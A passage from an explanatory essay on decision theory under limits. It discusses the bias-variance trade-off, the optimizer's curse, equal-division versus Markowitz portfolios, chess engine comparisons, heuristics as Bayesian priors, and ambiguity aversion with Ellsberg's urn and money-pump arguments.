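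Oesterheld and colleagues reply that the theory the critic wants is impossible. They argue that no theory could tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computer time on any given problem, or what odds to accept on a single famous conjecture. In their view, we can only expect an agent to learn from many problems, and it need not start out betting 50–50 on digits of pi. The proof that nobody can calculate a logical inductor's speed of convergence supports them, since it applies to every reasoner that meets the logical induction standard, not just to one inefficient algorithm.

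This is a good reply to someone who wants one guarantee for all problems, but narrower problems should still come with guarantees. Aaronson's result has explicit bounds, and its explicit schedule lets one calculate the wait for the tenth hypothesis. Computer scientists similarly study how an algorithm's running time grows with ever larger inputs, then check the constants before using it.

Limit results are more informative when they are negative. If an agent fails to learn a simple pattern even with unlimited time, the problem is its method, not a lack of resources. If no algorithm can have a property, a bounded agent has no reason to try to approach it for its own sake. A positive result shows only that a property appears eventually, which may not be within what Cotton-Barratt called reasonable time.

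The table lists the main properties, starting with the ones that appear under the weakest conditions.

| Property | When it appears | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better options more often than by default | As soon as b is above 0 | Ortega and colleagues |
| Play close to a correlated equilibrium | When calibrated players respond to their forecasts over many rounds | Foster and Vohra |
| Agreement to within ε | After on the order of 1/ε² bits, but with a computing time exponential in 1/ε⁶ for agents who simulate perfect Bayesians | Aaronson |
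| Earning at least what an option verifiably guarantees | On average in the long run, with slightly more computation than the hypotheses need | Oesterheld and colleagues |
| Near-certainty about the nth theorem in an easily generated list by day n | From some unspecified day onwards | Garrabrant and colleagues |
| Exact Nash equilibrium in every game | No known polynomial-time method | Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou |
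| Certainty of choosing the best option | Only as b grows without limit | Ortega and colleagues |
| Full coherence, with credence 1 in every theorem | Only in the limit of unlimited time | Garrabrant and colleagues |
| Fair tests of every hypothesis as fast as the agent | Never | Oesterheld and colleagues |
| Coherence in the limit together with growing certainty about every true generalisation | Never, for any computable method | Garrabrant and colleagues |

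## When does a simple rule beat an attempt at the ideal calculation?

The agents described so far fall short of the ideal because computation takes time, memory or effort. Even an agent without these limits may do worse by attempting the ideal calculation than by following a crude rule, because the calculation needs inputs, such as the average return on each share in a portfolio, that she usually has to estimate from limited data. A method that would give the best choice with the true inputs can turn small errors in the estimates into large mistakes.

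### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose someone wants to estimate a quantity whose true value, unknown to her, is 1. She has one measurement of it. The measuring process is right on average but has a variance of 4, so a measurement is typically off by about 2. Statisticians often judge a method of estimation by its average squared error, which has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

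Bias is the difference between the method's average estimate and the truth. Variance is how much the estimate would change from one data set to another. Noise is unpredictable variation in the quantity she is predicting, which no method can remove. Noise is zero here because the quantity is fixed.

| Method | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the measurement | 0 | 4 | 4 |
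| Always guess 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take a fifth of the measurement | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

Taking a fifth of the measurement makes the estimate too low by 0.8 on average but divides the variance by 25. For any fraction c, the error is (1 − c)² + 4c², which is lowest when c is one fifth. If she had to predict the next measurement instead of the quantity itself, its noise would add 4 to each of the three errors.

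Always guessing 0 ignores the only available evidence, yet its expected squared error is a quarter of that from trusting the measurement. The rule works because the true value is close to 0. If the true value were 5, guessing 0 would give a squared error of 25, while the expected squared error from using the measurement would still be 4. The rule also loses its advantage as data accumulate, because the average of n measurements has a variance of only 4/n.

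| Number of measurements | Error from using their average | Error from always guessing 0 | Error from the best fraction of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.038 |

### The optimiser's curse

An agent who compares several estimates and picks the highest is also likely to pick one that is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose ten options all have a true value of 0, and the agent has an independent estimate of each that is right on average and has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.54, so the agent expects 1.54 on average and gets 0. With three options the average disappointment is 0.85, and with four it is 1.03.

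*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative. The option the agent picks has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option is. Since the estimate of the best option is right on average, the estimate of the chosen one is on average right or too high.

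The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the agent is then more likely to pick the best one. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. If the options are worth −3, 0 and 3, the average disappointment falls to 0.07. Smith and Winkler first published the 0.54 figure as 0.22 and corrected it in 2007.

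Errors that the estimates share also do less harm than independent ones. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three quarters of the time, so the higher estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, they are equal, and whichever is chosen is right on average.

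An agent can be disappointed without having chosen badly. In the example with ten equal options, she could not have chosen better. But she will lose if she acts on the size of the estimate. Suppose she already has something worth 0, and switching to one of the ten options means losing 0.5. If she takes the estimates at face value, she will switch about 97.5% of the time and lose 0.5 each time, while someone who never switches loses nothing.

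Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior credence about how good such options tend to be. Suppose the agent expects true values to average 0 with a variance of 1. If an estimate has an error variance of v, she should divide it by 1 + v. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 9 then shrinks to 0.3, while an estimate of 1 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 0.5, so the option that looked worse is the better choice. Ben-Haim reports that Smith and Winkler proved that ranking options this way avoids the optimizer's curse, but he objects that it is unclear where the agent would get the prior.

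She can sometimes get it from the options themselves. Suppose she has estimates of 100 options, each with an error variance of 4, and the variance across the estimates is 5. Errors account for 4 of this, so the variance of the true values is probably about 1, and she should move each estimate four fifths of the way towards the overall average. Statisticians call this a hierarchical analysis. According to a 2026 blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did a similar paper published a year later. An agent with only three options can learn much less from the spread of the estimates.

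### Dividing money equally

In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz worked out the best way to divide money among risky assets for an investor who cares only about the average and the variance of her return. The investor needs to know each asset's average return and variance, and how each pair of assets moves together, which comes to 1,325 numbers for 50 assets. Rabbi Issac bar Aha gave a much simpler rule in about the fourth century that requires none of these numbers. He advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third "ready to hand".

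In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared dividing money equally among the available assets with 14 models of optimal portfolio choice on seven datasets. They estimated each model's inputs from past returns and recorded how the resulting portfolio did afterwards. No model was consistently better than equal division on the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation), the certain return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or the amount of trading.

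In *1/N* (2006), a draft of the study, DeMiguel and colleagues explain the problem with an extreme example. Two assets both return 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. An investor who knew this would put half her money in each. Suppose she instead estimates the first asset's average return at 9%. Because the two assets nearly always move together, buying the first and selling the second looks like a nearly riskless profit. Markowitz's formula then gives a weight of 635% to the first asset and −535% to the second, so she would have to borrow and sell holdings of the second worth more than five times her wealth. She expects to earn 14.4% a year, but she will average 8%, the same as with an equal split, and her standard deviation will be about 26% instead of 20%.

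DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data an investor would need before the basic Markowitz rule could be expected to beat equal division. With figures typical of the US stock market, she would need about 3,000 months of returns for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50. In practice, investors use 60 or 120 months. The researchers concluded that errors in estimating average returns do much more damage than errors in estimating how the assets vary together. Consistent with this, the model with the best Sharpe ratios ignored average returns and looked for the portfolio with the lowest variance, without allowing the sale of borrowed assets. Even so, it was not significantly better than equal division on any of the seven datasets.

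A theoretical account came later from Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*. For a large number of assets N and T months of data, they showed that the basic Markowitz rule achieves roughly the following share of the best possible Sharpe ratio S:

√[(1 − N/T) / (1 + N/(T·S²))].

If the best possible Sharpe ratio is 0.5 a year (about 0.144 a month), close to the S&P 500's, the Markowitz rule achieves about 27% of it with 25 assets and 120 months of data. If equal division achieves 85%, as Yuan and Zhou think quite possible, the Markowitz rule needs 3,205 months of data to match it, close to DeMiguel and colleagues' figure.

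They also explain why equal division can do so well. Suppose a single common factor, such as the state of the economy, drives all the assets, and each asset's remaining risk is independent of the others'. An investor who spreads her money over enough assets averages out these separate risks, leaving only the common one. Under these conditions, no other portfolio has a higher Sharpe ratio. Real markets match this description only roughly, and equal division did worse than a portfolio of S&P 500 shares chosen with hindsight.

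### In defence of optimisation

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the inputs, not the calculation, arguing that averages over a few recent years often give implausible expectations about future returns. When they used longer records, or even made up simple but plausible expectations, optimised portfolios usually beat equal division. Kritzman and colleagues repeated this argument in September 2025 on the website of State Street, a financial firm where two of them hold posts. In their view, preferring equal division implies that all information about returns and risks is worthless.

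DeMiguel and colleagues wrote that they used equal division only as a benchmark and were not recommending it, and they too called for better estimates of average returns. They also said optimisation should win when the record of data is long, the assets are few, and the ideal portfolio is much better than equal division. The two groups mainly disagree about how easily an investor can find good inputs. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) shows that even a modest ability to forecast returns makes optimisation worthwhile. This result helps only an investor who has good reason to think she can forecast.

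The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a leading advocate of simple rules, drew a stronger conclusion from the study. He told readers that someone choosing among fifty funds would need about five hundred years of data before optimisation did better. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, traced the claim to its source and found that the figure applies to the basic Markowitz rule under one set of assumptions about the market. However, DeMiguel and colleagues did find that more advanced methods need only moderately less data.

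A replication with data up to 2023 partly supports both sides. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, found no strategy that beat equal division on every dataset and measure, but more strategies beat it in particular cases than in the original study. On 11 US industry portfolios, the basic Markowitz rule had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.06, compared with 0.22 for equal division. The Markowitz rule would have reached 0.55 with perfect hindsight about the inputs. On another set of 24 US portfolios, it had a ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal division, although equal division still did better on the certain-return measure. An investor could not have known beforehand which result to expect.

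### Deviations from calculation in chess

Chess players know the rules exactly, so they have no average returns to estimate. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) examines whether expert chess players do worse when they depart from systematic calculation. The study covers 106,391 moves played in tournaments from 2014 to 2017 by professionals rated at least 2,500, excluding each player's first fifteen moves.

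For every position, they also recorded the move chosen by the chess program Stockfish 8, restricted to about the players' strength. The restricted program always searched to a depth of 12 moves and assumed that both sides would play the best continuation it found. The researchers then scored the player's move and the restricted program's move using the same program at a depth of 21, where it is stronger than any human. About 60% of the time, the two moves scored the same. Otherwise, the player's move scored higher in some positions and lower in others.

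Compared with players in balanced positions, players who were ahead by more than half a pawn were 7.9 percentage points more likely to choose a worse move than the program did. Players who were behind by that much were 3.1 points more likely to choose a better move and 2.5 points less likely to choose a worse one, but this advantage disappears if one also counts how much better or worse the moves were. In complicated positions, players chose both better and worse moves than the program more often, and the balance between the two barely changed.

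The study therefore shows that a deviation from this benchmark need not be a mistake. But the researchers chose a program about as strong as the players, so good and bad deviations were bound to partly offset each other. The restricted program also follows one fixed procedure, and nothing suggests that it is the best one for a human mind.

Strittmatter and colleagues suggest, partly because faster moves tended to be better, that experience and intuition explain the good deviations. They state that faster moves also deviated from the program more often, but in their regression each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.2-percentage-point higher chance of deviating. Two thirds of that increase came from worse moves. Players probably spend more time on positions they find difficult, and the researchers' measure of complexity may not capture all of that difficulty, so this result does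 not show that thinking longer makes players worse.

Chess engines play better when they calculate more. The researchers estimate that searching to a depth of 21 instead of 12 raises Stockfish's rating from about 2,700 to about 3,150. A player with that advantage should score about 93% of the available points. An investor who computes Markowitz's formula to more decimal places gains nothing comparable, because her main errors are in the inputs.

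### Ecological rationality

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a rule ecologically rational if it suits the structure of the environment where people use it. On this view, checking whether a rule is coherent or uses all the evidence is not enough to tell whether it is rational. Simple rules save effort, which is the defense given in earlier sections, but Gigerenzer argues that ignoring information can also make a rule more accurate.

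In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton discuss a comparison of methods for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two schools has more dropouts. Each method was given a set of clues, such as attendance and average income. Multiple regression estimates a weight for every clue and adds up the results. Tallying gives every clue equal weight and counts how many favour each answer. Take-the-best, which some people also used in Krueger and colleagues' gambling task, relies on the most reliable clue that distinguishes the two things. The table shows each method's average accuracy over 20 datasets.

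| Method | On the data used to set it up | On new data |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |

Regression fitted the known data best but predicted the new data worst, because its weights partly reflected accidents of the sample and so had high variance. The simple rules were more biased but varied less from sample to sample. Take-the-best also looked at only 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other two.

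The structure of the environment determines how much bias a simple rule has. Suppose three clues have true weights of 4, 2 and 1. The first clue outweighs the other two together, and the second outweighs the third, so take-the-best always gives the same answer as the correct weighted sum. If the weights are equal, tallying always matches the weighted sum. But if they are 3, 2 and 2, take-the-best chooses wrongly whenever the other two clues both oppose the first.

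Take-the-best is an odd rule by the standards of decision theory, because no number of lesser clues can outweigh the first one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects it with preferences that violate the continuity condition, like those of Camara's greedy investor. The violation does no harm in the example with weights of 4, 2 and 1.

The differences in the table are only a few percentage points, and ordinary regression is not a very strong benchmark. When data are scarce, statisticians often use versions of regression that shrink the weights instead. The results show that ignoring information can work better than using it badly, but a method that uses it well might work better still.

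### Heuristics as strong priors

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018) that tallying and take-the-best give the same answers as Bayesian inference in the limit of an infinitely strong prior.

In the measurement example, suppose the agent's prior credences about the quantity form a bell curve centred on 0. If the variance of this prior is 1, her estimate under Bayes' rule is a fifth of the measurement. If the variance is 0, the prior is infinitely strong, and she guesses 0 whatever she measures. If the variance is infinite, the prior has no influence, and her estimate is the measurement itself. The crude rule of always guessing 0 and full trust in the data are therefore opposite ends of one scale, and the best method is between them.

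Suppose an agent knows which way each clue points but expects all the weights to be close to zero. As this prior becomes stronger, the data have less influence, and the ratios between the estimated weights approach one. Only these ratios affect which answer the agent chooses, so it ends up tallying, or simply counting clues. Parpart and colleagues derived take-the-best from a different prior, which makes the agent ignore correlations between clues.

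They then varied the strength of the prior, with the heuristics at one extreme and ordinary regression at the other. In every simulation, some intermediate strength did best. They concluded that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it. They also concluded that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment, not because they are simple. Their comparison deliberately set aside limits on computation, so it does not count against heuristics that save effort.

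Portfolios show a similar pattern, within limits. Yuan and Zhou found that mixing equal division with an optimised portfolio beats equal division when there are few assets for the amount of data, but not when there are relatively many. Several of DeMiguel and colleagues' 14 models were Bayesian, and none of those consistently beat equal division. So a prior weaker than a heuristic's does not guarantee better results, because the prior also has to be good and the agent has to find it.

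### Could the agent have used the better method?

The investor who puts 635% of her wealth in one asset copies the ideal agent's maximisation but treats her estimates as certain. A fully rational agent would avoid this mistake because its credences about the true average returns would reflect how little a few years of data can establish. Simple rules have beaten partial copies of the ideal like hers, but by the ideal agent's own credences, no rule can be expected to beat the full calculation.

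This explains why a heuristic succeeds, but it may not give the agent anything better to use. In the measurement example, one fifth is the best fraction only if the truth is 1 away from 0. In general, if the truth is θ, the best fraction is θ²/(θ² + 4), so she needs to know θ to calculate it. If she uses her one noisy measurement in place of θ, her expected squared error is about 2.2. That is better than the 4 she would get from trusting the measurement, but more than twice the error of the crude rule of always guessing 0.

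An agent who faces many similar problems is in a better position. The agent with estimates of 100 options could work out from their spread that she should keep about a fifth of each estimate's difference from the average. Parpart and colleagues could compare many strengths of prior because they had data to test them on. Someone making a single unfamiliar decision has no such set of estimates or data. She may not be able to do better than a rule that has worked in situations that seem similar, even if she knows that some Bayesian method would beat it.

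An agent who always guesses 0 can still use the theory to decide when to abandon that rule. The rule amounts to an infinitely strong prior, which makes sense as an approximation when data are scarce, but an agent who had such a prior would never learn anything. If she thinks the truth is probably about 1 away from 0, and knows that each measurement has a variance of 4, she should switch to the average once she has more than four measurements. If the truth is 1 away, then after 100 measurements guessing 0 has 25 times the expected squared error of using the average.

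## What is ambiguity aversion, and would a fully rational agent show it?

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which the agent has no data about some of the relevant probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent compares four gambles on one ball drawn at random.

| Gamble | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
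|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Both times they choose the gamble with known odds, which makes them ambiguity averse. (Ambiguity is uncertainty about the odds themselves.)

### Why no set of credences fits these choices

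Suppose someone has credences r, b and y in red, black and yellow, and always prefers the gamble she thinks more likely to win. If she prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then r is greater than b. If she also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r, which contradicts the first result. Because every gamble has the same two prizes, the contradiction holds however much she values $100 or dislikes risk.

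The choices also violate an axiom of Savage's theory called the sure-thing principle. Gambles 1 and 2 both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Raising that payment to $100 in both turns Gamble 1 into Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 into Gamble 4. According to the principle, a change that affects both options equally should not reverse her preference between them.

Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, shows that unknown odds do not make a single bet riskier, if risk means variance, though people often defend avoiding unknown odds as ordinary caution about risk. A bet that pays $1 with a known chance of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25. If the chance is instead equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the variance is 0.16 in either case, and not knowing which case applies adds 0.09, so the total is again 0.25.

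This is no longer true if the agent expects to bet more than once on the same urn. For two bets, the variance is 0.5 with known odds and 0.68 with unknown ones, because the unknown chance is high for both bets or low for both. Halevy and Feltkamp showed in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion* that a risk-averse agent with ordinary credences will avoid unknown odds if she thinks she may face several related bets. An ideal agent could therefore prefer known odds without being averse to ambiguity as such.

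### How common and how strong is it?

Experiments commonly find that people choose the known odds 60–70% of the time. But when people stand to lose money, or when the chance of winning is small, they often prefer the unknown odds.

In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve found much less ambiguity aversion than they had expected. They used packs of cards instead of an urn and varied the proportion of red cards. For each participant they estimated the proportion at which red was as attractive as black, and the proportion at which "not red" was as attractive as "not black". Someone who treats black and the third colour as equally likely is indifferent at one third in both cases. An ambiguity-averse person is indifferent at a lower proportion in the first case than in the second.

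About a third of the observations were close to one third on both measures, more than any rival theory could explain. In the best statistical model, people started from roughly equal credences and made occasional errors, slightly more often in the direction of ambiguity aversion. If Binmore and colleagues had looked only at the choice between red and black, they would have counted 53% to 73% of observations as strongly ambiguity averse, depending on the version of the experiment. But many participants who avoided black did not also avoid "not black", so their aversion was inconsistent.

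The researchers had also counted and shuffled the cards in front of participants to show that they were not cheating. They cite another study in which people became more ambiguity averse after being reminded that experimenters may deceive them.

Another possible explanation is that people find ambiguous bets hard to think about. In 2007, Yoram Halevy found that the students who disliked unknown odds were mostly those who also mishandled known odds presented in two stages. One such bet uses a pack that is either 25% or 75% red, with an equal chance of each. A person has to combine the two stages to see that the overall chance of red is one half.

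In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti repeated the comparison with 84 actuaries and 125 students. On average, the students valued the two-stage bet 13.6% less than a simple bet on a half-red pack. The actuaries valued it only 2.3% less, a difference that may have been due to chance. Yet both groups valued a bet on a pack of unknown composition about 19% less than the simple bet.

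Both groups also valued a very simple ambiguous bet, on a pack that was either all red or all black with unknown odds, 12–13% less than a bet on the half-red pack. When they knew that the two possibilities were equally likely, they valued the two bets about the same. Aydogan and colleagues concluded that complexity explains part of the students' ambiguity aversion and none of the actuaries'. This is evidence that ambiguity aversion is not just a mistake in arithmetic, though trained people can make other kinds of mistake.

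### The maxmin rule

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a theory that allows Ellsberg's choices. Their agent has a set C of probability distributions instead of one, and values an act f at

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of Σ P(s)·u(f(s)),

where the sum covers every possible state of the world s. In words, she works out the expected utility of each act under the least favourable distribution in her set, and picks the act for which this figure is highest. The rule is called maxmin expected utility.

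Suppose utility equals money and the agent's set allows any proportion of black to yellow balls. Gamble 2 is worth 0 in its worst case, where there are no black balls, so she prefers Gamble 1, which is worth 33.3. Gamble 3 is worth 33.3 in its worst case, where there are no yellow balls, so she prefers Gamble 4, which is worth 66.7. These are Ellsberg's choices, and no single distribution can reproduce them because the two worst cases are opposites.

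Ilut and Schneider (2022) point out in *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity* that even a very small set of probabilities leads to choices that differ from those under expected utility. If the agent puts the chance of black between 0.32 and 0.35, she still prefers Gambles 1 and 4, but gives up little to have them.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom so that it applies only when the option mixed with both of the others is a certain payoff. They also added an axiom that if two acts are equally good, picking one at random with known odds is at least as good as choosing either.

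For example, an agent with the widest set values a bet on black and a bet on yellow at 0 each. If she tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on, she has exactly a one-third chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth 33.3. Under full independence, the mixture would be worth no more than either bet.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that a perfectly rational agent would have a single credence in each proposition. In his example, someone offers an agent two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. An agent who takes both bets gains $5 whether or not H is true.

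If the probability of H is p, the expected value of bet A is 15 − 25p and that of bet B is 25p − 10. Suppose the agent's set of probabilities runs from 0.1 to 0.8. In the worst case, bet A is worth −5 (when p is 0.8) and bet B is worth −7.5 (when p is 0.1). An agent who applies maxmin to each bet separately rejects both and misses the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

An agent with a single credence p never rejects both bets. Bet A is favourable if p is below 0.6 and bet B is favourable if p is above 0.4, so at least one is always favourable. She may still take only one of them. If p is 0.7, for example, she takes only B, from which she expects $7.50.

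A defender of maxmin can reply that the agent should plan ahead, since she knows that both offers are coming.

| Plan | Result if H is true | Result if H is false | Worst expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Take A only | −$10 | $15 | −5 |
| Take B only | $15 | −$10 | −7.5 |
| Take both | $5 | $5 | 5 |

Maxmin recommends taking both, and the agent has no reason to abandon the plan halfway. Once she has A, refusing B would leave her with a worst case of −5, while accepting it makes her sure of $5. Elga's example is therefore a good argument against an agent who treats each bet as if it were the only one, but it does not refute maxmin for an agent who considers her whole position. (If she doesn't know that B is coming, she may refuse A and miss the $5, but she could not have foreseen this.)

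### Paying to avoid information

Planning is harder when the agent learns something along the way. Suppose she chooses between Gambles 3 and 4, so yellow pays $100 either way and she picks red or black as her other winning colour. If she chooses before learning anything about the draw, she picks black, which has a worst-case expected payoff of about $66.70.

Now suppose someone will first tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, she conditionalizes each probability distribution in her set. Depending on the number of black balls, the chance of red is now between one third and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and two thirds. Red has the better worst case, so she picks it. Looking ahead, she can see that listening will leave her with Gamble 3, which she values at 33.3, instead of Gamble 4, so she would pay up to $33 not to be told.

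An agent who maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that she can't expect to lose by receiving it before she chooses.

The maxmin agent could listen and then stick to her original plan of betting on black. But if yellow had paid nothing, she would have faced the choice between Gambles 1 and 2 and planned to bet on red. So her choice after learning that the ball is not yellow would depend on how much yellow would have paid, although she can no longer receive that payment.

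Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. They think people make Ellsberg's choices by applying habits that are useful elsewhere to a laboratory problem where they don't fit. The effect of suspicion in experiments is consistent with this, since it makes sense to avoid unknown odds when the person offering the bet may have chosen them.

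### Gustafsson's coin toss

In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) developed an argument by Howard Raiffa to show that Ellsberg's preferences can lead to a definite loss. Suppose a fair coin decides which pair of gambles the agent faces. On heads she chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and on tails between Gambles 3 and 4. In either case, she has to pay $1 to get the gamble she prefers, whether or not she wins it. If her preferences are strong enough, she will pay for Gamble 1 on heads and for Gamble 4 on tails.

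Before the coin lands, we can compare this plan with taking Gamble 2 on heads and Gamble 3 on tails without paying anything.

| Ball drawn | Following her preferences | Taking Gambles 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $99 on heads, −$1 on tails | $0 on heads, $100 on tails |
| Black | −$1 on heads, $99 on tails | $100 on heads, $0 on tails |
| Yellow | −$1 on heads, $99 on tails | $0 on heads, $100 on tails |

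Whatever the colour of the ball, the first plan gives her an even chance of $99 or −$1, and the second gives her an even chance of $100 or $0, which is $1 better. Even a maxmin agent prefers the second plan before the toss, because the coin removes all the ambiguity, but after the toss she wants to pay the dollar.

Gustafsson relies on four principles of rationality. If an agent strictly prefers one option to another, she should still prefer it when it is made very slightly worse. She should not follow one plan when she prefers another that is available. She should prefer a prospect if each of its outcomes is better than an equally likely outcome of the alternative. Finally, rational preferences should not force her to break these rules in any possible situation. Someone could reject the last principle by arguing that situations that force a violation are rare and usually have to be set up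 on purpose. This argument is reasonable for an ordinary person but less convincing for an ideal agent, whose preferences are supposed to work in every situation.

Planning ahead can prevent the loss only if the agent keeps to a plan that she would rather abandon. In Elga's example she never wanted to abandon the plan, but here she has to take Gamble 2 on heads when she would gladly pay to swap it for Gamble 1. Some philosophers think a rational agent can be resolute in this way. Gustafsson would object that she is acting against her preferences at the time of choice.

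### A more general argument

A new theory of ambiguity aversion might avoid the problems of maxmin. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) try to rule this out in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, with an argument that does not depend on how the agent represents her uncertainty.

Suppose an agent would rather bet on heads in a coin toss than on there being life on other planets, and would also rather bet on tails than on there being no such life. A reliable informant who knows both answers offers to tell her whether they "match", meaning that either the coin landed heads and there is life, or it landed tails and there is none.

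If they match, bets on heads and on life pay in the same cases, so she is indifferent between them. She is also indifferent between bets on tails and on no life. If they do not match, a bet on life is equivalent to a bet on tails, and a bet on no life to a bet on heads. She must then consider tails at least as good as heads, or heads at least as good as tails.

In the first case, she also considers life at least as good as heads, so she knows beforehand that she will stop preferring heads to life whichever answer the informant gives. In the second case, the same thing happens to her preference for tails over no life. Elga and Gustafsson argue that someone who is certain to lose a preference in this way can be led to give up, for nothing, something she could have kept for free.

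The argument assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after she hears the answer. It also assumes that once she has ruled out a possibility, what a bet would have paid in that case no longer matters to her. The agent who sticks to black because yellow would have paid $100 rejects this last assumption. An ambiguity-averse agent with complete and transitive preferences must therefore either accept preferences that she knows will reverse when she hears the answer, or keep caring about what a bet would have paid in cases she has ruled out.

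It can be reasonable to care about what might have happened. Suppose a parent has one indivisible treat and two equally deserving children, and tosses a coin to decide who gets it. The first child wins. The parent still has the same options as before, which are to give the treat to either child or toss again, but should now give it to the winner because the other child has already had a fair chance. Bradley and Stefansson note that preferences for fairness, like Ellsberg's preferences, raise problems in sequences of choices. But the parent can explain that the lost chance still matters because it affects how fairly the other child was treated. It is harder to explain why an agent who cares only about money should care how much a yellow ball would have paid.

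### Does the ideal agent need a single probability?

Ellsberg wrote that people who made these choices broke Savage's axioms "deliberately, without apology", and he asked whether they were clearly mistaken. Few of them changed their minds when he explained the axioms.

The arguments about sequences of choices show what an agent gives up by not having a single probability distribution, but they do not determine which one she should have. In their 2009 paper "Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?", Gilboa, Schmeidler and Andrew Postlewaite argued that choosing a prior without any information is arbitrary, and that it can be more rational to admit having no basis for a prior than to pretend otherwise. In their view, rationality requires a compromise between having consistent beliefs and being able to justify them.

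Ilut and Schneider give an example that makes this view attractive. Several climate models give widely different chances that the sea will rise by more than a foot by 2050, averaging one third. Later, all the models give a chance of one third. An agent with a single credence values insurance against the rise the same as before, even though the science has become much more certain. An ambiguity-averse agent who would lose from the rise would pay more for the insurance while the estimates differ.

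A defender of expected utility can answer that the agreement matters in other ways. Before the agreement, the agent had more reason to wait for further research, and new data would have changed her credence more. But if she has to decide today whether to buy insurance and will learn nothing more before 2050, her chance of needing it is one third with or without the agreement.

Savage limited his theory to what he called small worlds, in which an agent can list all the relevant possibilities in advance. Binmore and colleagues note that he called its use outside them "preposterous". Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, argues that ambiguity aversion is permissible when the ambiguity is objective rather than merely a reflection of the agent's attitude. An agent with unlimited computing power could list far more possibilities than we can, so more situations would be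 small worlds for it, but listing them would not give it their probabilities.

Ellsberg's urn shows how two ideal agents can disagree. One might consider every number of black balls from 0 to 60 equally likely. Another might consider each of the 60 balls equally likely to be black or yellow, independently of the others. Both start with a credence of one third that the first ball will be black, and both are coherent. If someone then removes the 30 red balls, draws one of the rest at random, sees that it is black, and puts it back, the first agent's credence that the next ball will be black is about 67%, while the second's is about 51%. Both have calculated correctly, but they started with different probabilities for the possible mixtures, and more computing power will not resolve that disagreement.

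A maxmin agent has a similar problem, because her choice of which distributions to put in her set may be arbitrary. If she has no reason to choose a credence of 0.45, she may also have no reason to choose a range from 0.1 to 0.8 over one from 0.2 to 0.7.

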